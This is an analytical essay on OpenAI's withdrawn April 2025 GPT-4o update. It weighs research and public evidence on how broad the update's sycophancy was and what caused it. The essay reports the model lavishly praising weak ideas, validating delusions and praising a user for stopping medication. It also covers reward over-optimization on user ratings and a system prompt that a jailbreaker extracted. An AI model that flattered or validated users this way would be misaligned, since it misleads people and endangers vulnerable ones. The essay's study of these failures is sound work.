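# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback as evidence about broad approval-seeking

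## What is sycophancy, and what could make it broad?

In research on language models, sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. A chatbot is sycophantic if it endorses a false claim because the user made it, calls a weak essay brilliant, or reassures a person who has plainly behaved badly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered and validated users in many kinds of conversation. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It is harder to determine whether the update strengthened one general tendency to seek approval or changed several separate habits at once.

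### How developers train a chat model

In pretraining, the developer trains a large language model to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, including a dialogue between a user and an assistant, but its continuations aren't necessarily helpful or true. Everything the developer does afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant is called post-training.

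Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people or existing models write good responses to a wide range of prompts and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and each training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called a reward signal, and there is normally more than one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company's signals try to capture whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec (its published rules for model behavior), and whether users like them. Each signal has a weight, and together they shape the final model. Adding a signal therefore dilutes the others, even if the developer leaves them unchanged. OpenAI believes something like this happened in April,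 when the combined changes weakened a "primary reward signal" that had been holding sycophancy in check.

(Many developers use preference optimization instead of reinforcement learning, or alongside it. They take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and train the model directly to make the chosen one more likely than the other.)

It matters a lot who does the rating. A hired rater who compares two answers about somebody else's marriage has instructions to follow and nothing at stake. Feedback from the user who wrote the prompt is valuable because that user knows things the rater cannot, such as whether the code ran. But the user has a stake in the answer when it judges their own essay, theory or quarrel. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT is a looser measure than a vote between two answers, since it rates a single answer without a comparison and comes only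 from users who bother to click.

Users favored validating answers more than hired raters did on some moral and interpersonal questions, but not overall. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared two datasets to see how often people preferred the more validating answer. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, a public website, people typed their own questions and voted between two models' answers. The overall preference for validation was weak in both. The preferred answer was more validating than its rival more often than it was less so, by 10.6 percentage points among the crowdworkers and 8.6 among the Arena voters. But on moral and interpersonal claims that an automated grader had marked as invalid, the margin was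 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and only 3.4 in HH-RLHF. The two datasets contain different prompts and different models' answers, so the rater's role may not explain the whole difference, but it is in the direction one would expect if people mind correction most when their own conduct is in question.

### Three forms of sycophancy

Early writing on sycophancy included a motive in the definition. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra described sycophants who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy", and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) draws on that description for its questionnaire. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) likewise defines AI sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. Under such a definition, calling the April update sycophantic already assumes that it sought approval, which leaves nothing to investigate. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*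 (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, offers a more useful definition. It treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs, whatever the cause, because most experiments cannot observe intent.

Researchers have studied agreement with false claims more than any other form of sycophancy. Suppose a user writes that water boils hotter in the mountains, so eggs need less time, and the model agrees and suggests taking a minute off. (Water boils at a lower temperature at altitude, so the eggs need longer.) This is sycophancy rather than ignorance only if the same model correctly answers a neutral question about boiling points. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) applies this condition in its experiments by keeping only questions that the model could answer correctly on its own.

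Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user. For example, a user asks whether a birthday verse rhyming "fifty today" with "hip hip hooray" scans, and the model answers that few people have such a poetic gift. A model can praise without agreeing, as when it calls a question brilliant and then corrects the mistake in it, or agree without praising. How much praise is too much depends on the person and the achievement. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who has done a sum but would sound silly said to an engineer. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2026) therefore measures excess as the praise given minus the praise warranted, with more praise warranted the further a contribution exceeds what one would expect of that user. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning and 0.3% of those on chemistry, so even a single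 form of sycophancy can vary widely by subject.

In the third form, the model validates the user's feelings and accepts his framing, which it can do without a false claim or a compliment. For example, a user explains that he read his girlfriend's messages because he felt insecure, that she is now furious, and asks how to calm her down. The model tells him that his need for reassurance is completely understandable and suggests some soothing phrases, accepting that her anger is the problem. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines this as excessive preservation of the user's "face", Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person tries to maintain in company. Because such questions often have no correct answer, the paper compares models with people. On requests for personal advice, eight models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases on average, against 22% for human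 respondents, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, against 60%. Human advice is an imperfect standard, since some of it is brusque, but the models also differed from people in judging fault. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, the models told 42% of the writers whom readers had blamed that they were not at fault.

Test scores already cast some doubt on how closely these forms of sycophancy are related. Cheng and colleagues found Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the least sycophantic of their eight models, whereas SycEval, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives up an answer under pushback, had ranked it the most sycophantic of the models tested. Experts also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Of the 106 experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% called it a significant problem in current systems. They mostly agreed that overt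 flattery counts, but were divided over softened criticism and a deferential tone.

### When agreement is not sycophantic

Users are often right, so a model that always contradicted them would be useless. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) proposed that a response is sycophantic when all three of these conditions hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a flattering view of themselves; the response shifts toward that cue; and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. Telling a grieving user that her sadness makes sense is ordinary empathy rather than sycophancy, because it meets only the first two conditions.

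A model is sometimes right to change its answer in response to a user. *BASIL* (Atwell et al., 2025) starts from the premise that a user's statement may itself be evidence. If a traveler says that the station notice board shows her train as cancelled, a model should revise its directions. If she only asks "Are you sure?", she has given it almost no new evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that a revision should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is true. It explains agreement with false claims as a failure of a generally useful process, in which the model gives the user's unsupported assertion too much weight. In its test, Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, which makes Opus look far better. But when the suggestion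 came from a credible source such as a textbook, the figures were 27% and 98%, and half of the suggestions in the test were correct. Opus 5's apparent resistance to sycophancy may therefore be partly a reluctance to change its answer even when it has good reason to.

### Three explanations of a broad change

If a model endorses more false claims, praises more lavishly and validates more bad conduct after a single update, there are at least three possible explanations.

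On the shared-disposition account, all these behaviors come from one internal tendency to seek the user's approval, which training strengthened. If so, weakening that tendency should reduce every form of sycophancy, and strengthening it should produce sycophancy even in kinds of conversation where training never rewarded it. "Seeking approval" also has to mean more than "being agreeable". The behavior should follow whatever wins approval, so a user who obviously enjoys blunt criticism should get it, and the behavior should fade when there is nobody to please. Shapira and colleagues tested that last prediction on factual questions by telling four frontier models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief biased the answers by about the same amount in both cases. This counts against approval as the explanation of factual agreement,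 at least on multiple-choice questions, but it isn't evidence about praise or validation.

On the broad-signal account, a single reward signal can make a model more agreeable in many kinds of conversation, even if no common tendency links them. A model might have separate habits for factual disputes, comments on people's writing and users in distress. If the signal scores answers in all of these conversations and favors the agreeable answer in each, the habits will shift together. On this account, the size of each change should depend on how strongly the signal favored agreement in that kind of conversation. Where the signal favored correction, the model should have become more willing to correct users.

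A third possibility, between these two, is that training changed the model's character or style. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer, because training on it makes the Assistant more like that character in other ways too. Rewarding kind words might therefore produce a warm, accommodating character that also avoids contradiction, because these traits go together in human writing. The behaviors would have a common cause inside the model, as in the shared-disposition account, but the character would not be aiming to win approval, so it would presumably stay gentle even with a user who preferred to be scolded.

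Training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic even when no one's ratings are used. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer tone, keeping the content as close as they could, and fine-tuned five models on them, including GPT-4o. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on ordinary questions and 11 points higher when the user had stated a false belief. Three models trained on "cold" rewrites of the same responses did about as well as the originals or better. The warm rewrites contained validating language, so the training data already included some accommodation, but the models' agreement with false claims went beyond it.

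Transcripts alone are rarely enough to distinguish these explanations. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) instructed a model to play three personas in 948 awkward social situations. One persona agreed with people out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. A classifier that saw only the text identified the persona with 57.8% accuracy, and heavy flattery was the only reliable sign of the approval-seeker. Because the prompts specified these motives, the experiment cannot show which of them, if any, a chatbot has by default.

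### What caused the change, and how the model is organized

Discussions of the episode tend to conflate two questions. The first is which data, reward signal or weighting made the model more sycophantic. The second is whether the resulting model's sycophantic behaviors depend on a common tendency, on separate habits or on a character. OpenAI could answer the first completely, for example by repeating the training without the thumbs signal and finding that the flattery disappeared, and still know nothing about the second. A single signal can strengthen one tendency or many separate habits, and several unrelated changes to training can all strengthen the same tendency.

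A training stage may amplify a behavior that was already there. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three openly documented models at successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any training on preferences, the models' scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The developers of these models used answer pairs assembled in advance, not ratings from a live product, so the result does not rule out the thumbs signal as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. It does make it likely that some sycophancy was already present for the signal to amplify.

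In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) similarly found, from 741 snapshots of 30 models in training, that most of the models gave way to users before post-training began, and that post-training then raised or lowered the average amount. But post-training also largely determined which questions a model gave way on. For Tülu-3 8B, an open model, they tried to predict these questions from earlier snapshots, after allowing for answers that changed without any pressure. Using the snapshot taken after the model's own preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a sister model trained from the same base by another route removed 19%. Two models with similar average scores can therefore give way on different questions and fail different users.

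## What did the withdrawn update do?

OpenAI finished releasing the April update on Friday 25 April 2025 and began removing it the following Monday. Public knowledge of its behavior comes mainly from two company posts, interviews that employees later gave to the New York Times, and screenshots that users shared at the time. These sources make it fairly clear how the release went wrong and that the model became more flattering, but they provide much weaker evidence about how far the change extended.

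### Why OpenAI released it

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision for the Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe meant to improve science, coding or vaguer qualities such as intuition. The company kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then ran A/B tests, which compare results from groups of users given different versions of a product. Users preferred the responses of one candidate, which employees called HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the product team.

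Neither result measures sycophancy. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model that flattered people pleasantly enough could do well on all three. Neither of the company's posts gives figures from these tests, so outsiders can't tell how large HH's lead was.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a candidate and judge how it behaves. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, but that some expert testers were more concerned about tone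 and style, and some felt that the behavior was slightly off. According to both accounts, the company released HH despite these doubts because users had liked it. But if the Times's sources are right, staff identified the problem before any viral screenshots could have suggested it to them, so their judgment is unusually good evidence that the model had changed.

OpenAI had no test that could have confirmed or dismissed the worry, because none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

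### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI promised that the model would time its memory saving better and be stronger at solving problems in science and mathematics, and that "subtle changes" would make it more proactive. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that no new benchmark results accompanied this claim because the improvements were harder to quantify.

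Complaints started almost at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), first published on Saturday 26 April, already quoted Altman's admission that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattering excessively). On Sunday he wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included the March version, had made the model's personality too sycophantic and annoying.

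By then the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late on Sunday night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, as a quick remedy. On Monday 28 April it began moving users back to the version from late March, called GG inside OpenAI, which took around 24 hours. Free users came first. Altman announced on Tuesday that their rollback was complete and that paying users should follow later that day, according to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*. HH therefore ran with its original system prompt for only about three days. (DeepLearning.AI's newsletter item *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a version from November 2024 as the replacement. The Times's account is more likely to be right, since it fits OpenAI's statement that it restored the previous version.)

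OpenAI's short post of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer post on 2 May, OpenAI described the training changes and the warnings from testers, and admitted that it had not been testing for sycophancy before release.

Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox whom Nolan quoted, guessed that the model won its A/B tests and then caused an outcry because people prefer a flattering answer in a side-by-side comparison but find it unbearable when every answer flatters. Another possible explanation is that the people who complained differed from those in the tests. The A/B tests drew on a small sample of users, while the complaints came from OpenAI's "most vocal users", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries put it. Many others may have gone on liking HH. After the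 rollback, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, said that some users had appreciated its outgoing, emoji-rich personality (VentureBeat, 2025). The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence of what the typical user thought of the update, or whether they noticed it.

### What people documented

OpenAI's own description of the update's behavior is the broadest. The company wrote on 2 May that the model "aimed to please the user", and that besides flattering people it validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. This admission was against OpenAI's interest, and only OpenAI had access to the conversations. However, it gave no example or figure for any of these behaviors, and it did not explain whether it had found them in its own data or in public screenshots. "Aimed to please" also sounds like a finding about motive, though the rest of the description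 concerns what the model wrote.

The best-documented behavior is praise for weak ideas and ordinary remarks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user jokingly asked ChatGPT about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it answered that the plan "has potential". A Reddit user pitched a gag product, excrement on a stick, and reported that ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. According to VentureBeat (2025), Josh Whiton, a self-described AI philosopher, asked about his IQ in misspelled, ungrammatical English, and the model estimated it at 130 to 145. When another user complained about its sycophancy, the model answered that noticing this showed "a higher level of self-awareness than most", which was a poor way to win that user's approval, if approval was what it sought.

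Goldman (2025), a journalist, described a similar experience in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. Goldman had asked for feedback on ideas for an outline, as part of everyday work rather than as a test, and the replies grew more and more effusive, with phrases such as "a game-changer" and "great instincts". Goldman did not try the same outline with another version, and the ideas may have deserved some of the praise.

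OpenAI's statement is almost the only evidence that the update validated users' doubts. VentureBeat quoted a Reddit user whose friend had asked ChatGPT about relationship troubles. The user wrote that ChatGPT had once been good at this but now told the friend that every negative thought was correct and that the couple should break up. The account is second-hand and has no transcript, but it compares the model with its earlier behavior, which most screenshots do not.

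The evidence on anger is similar. Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, mentioned screenshots in which the chatbot appeared to praise someone for being angry at a person who had asked them for directions. The BBC attributed this claim to users and did not reproduce the test.

The advice to invest $30,000 is the clearest case of encouraging impulsive action, followed by the advice to break up. In a better-known exchange, ChatGPT approved of something the user claimed to have already done. The user said they had diverted a trolley to save a toaster, killing three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT replied that this wasn't "wrong", just "revealing" (CNN, 2025). The story was obviously invented, and the business plan for the stick may have been too. A model that plays along with a joke isn't necessarily being sycophantic, but suggesting a sum of money is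 harder to excuse as playing along. VentureBeat also reported that one user called a reply an "open endorsement" of terrorism, but it didn't print the reply, so readers can't judge whether the description was fair.

The replies to grandiose and delusional statements are more disturbing. In a screenshot that Nolan described, a user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", and GPT-4o answered, "That's incredibly powerful." An X account that often criticizes AI companies posted an example prompt from a supposed user who had stopped taking medication and left their family, believing the family was making radio signals come through the walls. The model told this user "good for you" and said it was proud of them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Vox's *When an AI tells you you're perfect* (2025) described users telling the model about a massive conspiracy against them,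 again relying on screenshots from X. A CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god and got a sensible answer, but she asked after the rollback, so she was testing the restored version.

In a separate exchange, one of the most widely reported, a user wrote that they had stopped their "meds" and undergone a spiritual awakening, and the model answered, "I am so proud of you." The BBC traced the story to Reddit, and OpenAI declined to comment on it. CNN also carried the exchange, and Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) repeated the BBC's report. These articles all appear to describe a single conversation, so they aren't independent confirmation.

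The example of disordered eating came from someone pretending to have the condition. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports, crediting Bloomberg, that the user claimed to embrace hunger pangs and dizziness and asked for affirmations celebrating them, which ChatGPT wrote. The answer was dangerous, but the user had asked for exactly that text, so it may reflect a failure to refuse a harmful request as much as any eagerness to please.

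None of these outlets published a case in which HH gave up a plain fact it could otherwise state correctly. *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of case reports on malfunctioning AI models, lists "reversal of correct positions under minimal user pressure" among the update's symptoms, but it names OpenAI's public communications as its source, and neither of the company's posts describes such reversals. The public examples are therefore evidence of a change in praise and in the validation of feelings and conduct. Apart from the replies to delusions, they provide little evidence about agreement with users' factual claims.

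### How strong is the evidence that the change was broad?

No published test appears to have compared the sycophancy of the April update with that of the version before or after it. Outside researchers had only a few days to run one, and may have had no practical way to do it. They normally test a model on thousands of prompts through its API, which lets a program send the prompts automatically. Neowin reported that the update was available only in ChatGPT, while The Decoder wrote that OpenAI's API still offered whichever model ChatGPT was using. The release notes give some support to Neowin's report, since OpenAI announced API access in the entry for the March update but did not mention it in the April entry.

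Later tests of "GPT-4o" cannot fill this gap. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found ChatGPT-4o more sycophantic than its successor, ChatGPT-5, but it ran its API tests in October, more than five months after the rollback. The study also gives a reason not to infer behavior from a product name. Its comparison of these API results with another team's from mid-August found that ChatGPT-4o had stayed roughly the same, while ChatGPT-5's behavior had completely reversed.

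People's impressions also can't reliably distinguish one version from another. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who believed that the April release had been objective and that only the versions after May became too agreeable. In *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user found the model "still the same" after 25 April, only chattier. These two comments don't outweigh OpenAI's admission that the update was "noticeably more sycophantic", but they are a reminder that people who noticed nothing unusual had little reason to post a screenshot.

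A genuine screenshot proves that the model gave a certain reply at least once, but not how often it did so. OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them had held just one conversation a week, and one conversation in a million had ended with praise for stopping medication, there would have been 500 such conversations in a week, more than enough for widespread news coverage. The same few screenshots could also have come from a model that gave this reply to half the people who raised the subject.

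Screenshots also tend to leave out the earlier messages, the user's custom instructions, anything the model had stored about the user, and the number of attempts it took to get a striking answer. The model version can be uncertain too. VentureBeat reported that the example about radio signals was posted on Monday 28 April, after OpenAI had edited the system prompt, so the reply may have been generated with the edited prompt. eWeek's *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem* recounts that users were already complaining of flattery after the March update, so an undated screenshot might predate the April one.

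The greatest difficulty is comparing different kinds of conversation. The update's effect on a behavior is its rate under HH minus its rate under GG, measured on the same prompts. In an invented example, praise for poor work rises from 20% of replies to 80%, while approval of stopping medication rises from 2% to 3%. Both behaviors would produce alarming screenshots, and a reader would naturally conclude that the model had become more sycophantic across the board, although the first change is sixty times as large in percentage points. The broad-signal account predicts larger changes wherever the reward favored agreement more strongly, and nobody can check that prediction using examples without rates.

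It would also be unsafe to infer HH's behavior in the missing domains from its behavior in the well-documented one. *Syco-bench*, a benchmark by the developer Tim Duffy that VentureBeat publicized at the time of the rollback, has four tests. They measure how far a model sides with the user against a friend, shifts its position toward the user's, favors an idea because the user had it, and goes along with delusions. Across the models tested, scores on the four were only weakly related. Some of the tests may be poor measures of sycophancy, according to the benchmark's own summary. But on this evidence, even a precise measure of HH's flattery would have been a poor guide to how it handled delusions.

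The most serious harms that people associate with GPT-4o mostly occurred over a longer period than the few days HH was in use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine hospitalizations and three deaths. They described such cases as occurring throughout the spring and summer, and did not attribute them to HH. Altman and other executives had started receiving emails in March from people who believed the chatbot was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI Craziness Notes* similarly connects the rise in delusional conversations with the 27 March update and a memory feature added on 10 April. Some of the people affected may have used HH for a few days during a much longer exchange, but GG was the default model before and after it. These cases show how much damage validating delusions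 can do. They also make it harder to blame that behavior on the April update, because a screenshot from 27 April is not evidence that GG would have answered differently a week earlier.

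## Was one reward change responsible?

A single reward change probably didn't cause the whole shift. User ratings are the best-supported contributor because they appear in each of OpenAI's main explanations. But OpenAI changed several things at once and, in its most detailed account, attributed the shift to their combination. The March version was also already sycophantic.

### Three accounts of the cause

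In a brief explanation on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" while adjusting the model's default personality, and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It said it routinely uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models the Model Spec, but did not suggest that the ratings had a new role in this update.

On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on user ratings, but it gave this only as an example of a change that may have contributed. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, "among others". OpenAI hedged nearly all of its claims about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part". It believed that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the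 shift.

The Times gave a much firmer account in November. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams gathered in a "war room" on Monday 28 April, examined the ingredients of the update and "discovered the culprit": they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The reporters had spoken to many employees, so they may have known of findings that OpenAI never published. But they don't explain how the teams identified the culprit. If the teams had settled the matter that Monday, it is odd that on Friday the company still called its assessment early and attributed the problem to several changes.

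OpenAI's two posts are also hard to reconcile. Thumbs ratings could be both an established practice and a new signal if OpenAI had previously used them less directly, for example to choose training examples, and turned them into a reward only in April. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, read the second post this way and was surprised, since the company had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. Or OpenAI may already have had one reward based on thumbs ratings and added another. Its release notes for August 2024 mention research methods "based on user feedback", without specifying what kind. If the reward was new, April was the first time that training directly favored whatever earned a thumbs-up; otherwise, the update strengthened a kind of training ChatGPT had already been getting for a while. The Times's wording, "weighted too heavily", is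 consistent with either explanation.

OpenAI (2025) discussed the subject again in a July podcast with its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley. One of them described "this very complicated mix of reward models" and said that training a model to earn more thumbs-up ratings can make it sycophantic if the mix is "balanced incorrectly". This is close to the Times's account, although the speaker blamed the balance rather than the ratings themselves. All these explanations come from people at one company, quite possibly drawing on one investigation, so their agreement on user feedback is weaker support than agreement among separate sources would be.

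### How the thumbs signal could have mattered

The thumbs signal could have pushed the model toward agreement directly, because users rated agreeable answers higher. It could also have done so indirectly, by weakening the primary reward signal's influence. Any other new signal could have had that second effect, even one that scored flattering and blunt answers the same.

OpenAI believes that user ratings directly encouraged sycophancy and that the primary reward signal lost influence, but these changes would have different effects. If the ratings encouraged sycophancy directly, it should have grown most in the kinds of conversation where users rewarded it. If the primary signal lost influence, the model should have gone back to whatever that signal had been suppressing, which need not match users' tastes. OpenAI did not explain what the primary signal measures, so outsiders can't predict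 which behaviors would have returned. It is also unclear how fresher data could weaken a reward signal, since data is not a reward. Perhaps the new data changed what the model trained on, or perhaps OpenAI was speaking loosely.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Nathan Lambert (2025), a post-training researcher, guesses that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and used its predictions as a reward. This reward model was probably too easy to over-optimize, meaning that GPT-4o could keep raising its score without giving better answers. If so, the thumbs signal could have had more influence than its weight suggested, because it is easier to raise a score with compliments than with better science answers. Lambert also claims that reinforcement learning with several rewards "will always hillclimb on the simplest one". That is too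 strong, since a simple reward with a tiny weight may have little effect. The rest is plausible, but it is an outsider's reconstruction from two paragraphs of OpenAI's post.

### Other changes in the same update

OpenAI tests many small adjustments to training independently and then combines them into one model. On 2 May it reported that each of April's changes "had looked beneficial individually". This doesn't show that the problem arose only from the combination, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. A single change could have made the model sycophantic and still looked beneficial, as the finished update did.

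Users' approval also influenced the update when OpenAI used A/B tests to choose among the candidate versions. If the candidates differed in how much they flattered people, choosing the most popular would tend to select a more flattering one, even if OpenAI had used no thumbs ratings in training. OpenAI had made this kind of selection before April 2025. Its August 2024 release notes introduced an update that ChatGPT users "tend to prefer", according to the company's experiments.

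Memory is a more complicated possible cause, because the word covers both a ChatGPT feature that stores facts about a user and draws on earlier conversations, and a change to the model that the April release notes described as "optimizing when it saves memories". OpenAI wrote that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. For example, a model that has stored the fact that a user is writing a novel and is proud of it could use that to flatter the user. Lambert points out that the effect is difficult to test, because the tester has to invent users with histories and preferences.

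The memory feature alone can't explain why the April update behaved differently from the March version if both had it switched on. In describing the rollback, OpenAI mentioned restoring the earlier model but not withdrawing memory. The feature could still have amplified a change that came from training.

Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, proposed a different link between memory and sycophancy. According to The Decoder, he wrote that the developers had originally meant to show users the profiles that the memory feature wrote about them. He said people reacted so badly to remarks such as "has narcissistic tendencies" that the developers hid the profiles and trained the model to be extremely sycophantic. He added that turning memory off would not undo this, because the training had changed the model itself. He is right about how training works, but his story is a weak explanation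 of the April update. He had worked at Microsoft, it is unclear whether the developers he described worked on ChatGPT, and nothing ties the events to April. He also described the flattery as deliberate, whereas OpenAI's Joanne Jang told Reddit users that it was unintentional, according to VentureBeat.

### The system prompt

The system prompt briefly seemed to be the cause. When Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced the first fix, he wrote that the company had launched "with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since found an "antidote". Willison (2025) then published a comparison of the old and new prompts, which a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from ChatGPT.

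The old prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and preferences ("Try to match the user's vibe") and to converse naturally and show "genuine curiosity". The new one began "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user" and included instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The other instructions hardly changed. In the fuller text of CL4R1T4S's *ChatGPT Personality v2 Change* (2025), part of a public collection of leaked prompts, both versions limit the model to one follow-up question and specify which tool to use when a user accepts an offer of a diagram. OpenAI therefore removed an instruction to imitate the user and added one against flattery at the same time.

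"Match the user's vibe" sounds like a recipe for sycophancy, and Willison at first presented the old prompt as the cause. A later note on the same page corrects this. OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase wasn't responsible, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. A phrase that was there all along can't by itself explain a change in late April. It could have contributed if the retrained model took the old instruction further than its predecessor had, but there is no published test of that. (McLaughlin's remark has outlived the correction: Georgetown Law repeated it in July in its account of what went wrong.)

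The size of the emergency edit's effect is also unknown. OpenAI wrote that it made the edit "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly" but gave no measurements. If the edit worked well, that would show that the model could still answer without flattery when told to, so training had not made the behavior unconditional. It wouldn't show that the change in training was shallow, because a model can obey an instruction to write only in lowercase and still go back to capital letters as soon as the instruction is gone.

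Success would not reveal how the model's sycophancy was organized, either. The new prompt asks for honesty and forbids flattery in general terms, so it could work by suppressing one underlying tendency to please or by correcting several separate habits. Partial success would be more informative. If the edit had stopped the compliments but the model had kept endorsing delusions, that would suggest that the two behaviors can occur independently, or at least that the word "flattery" doesn't cover both.

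OpenAI began the full rollback the next day, so it evidently did not regard the edit as a lasting solution. Jang told Reddit users that system prompts were too blunt to reliably steer nuanced behavior such as disagreeing gracefully. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, likewise states that prompts have "a more limited impact" than changes in post-training. Both statements are general judgments and don't measure the effect of this particular edit.

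According to the system card, OpenAI also adjusted the prompt of the model that stayed in production, so the March version did not come back exactly as it had been. Anyone who found ChatGPT more restrained in May than in late April was comparing different models with different prompts. To separate the effects of the two changes, OpenAI would have to run both models with both prompts on the same questions. Users encountered all four combinations at some point that spring, but no one seems to have published a sycophancy score for any of them.

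### The March version

The comparison is also weak because the March version was a poor example of a non-sycophantic model. Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates included it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries explicitly count it among the sycophantic versions. They report that OpenAI returned to it rather than to an older version to keep the March improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

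Altman and the Times both commented after the April update had become notorious, which might have influenced their view of the previous version. But eWeek had reported the complaints about the March version on 22 April, before the new rollout began. OpenAI described the restored model as "more balanced", which is compatible with those complaints, since a model can be more balanced than the April update and still flatter people.

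If the thumbs signal first entered training in April, it cannot have made the March version sycophantic. Something else must have, and that cause may have carried over into the next update. If OpenAI was already rewarding thumbs ratings in some form, as its first post might suggest, that could have made both versions sycophantic. In the March release notes, OpenAI promised better coding, closer attention to what users meant and slightly fewer emojis, but did not describe the training, so the notes don't help decide between these possibilities. Either way, the changes made between March and April can explain only the last part of an increase in sycophancy that had already begun.

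### Why users may reward agreement

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, proposed a reason to suspect the ratings in particular. In a comment that Lambert quotes, he called it "important and understudied" whether the person who judges an answer also wrote the prompt. He thought sycophancy "probably results" when the same person does both, especially when that person is a user.

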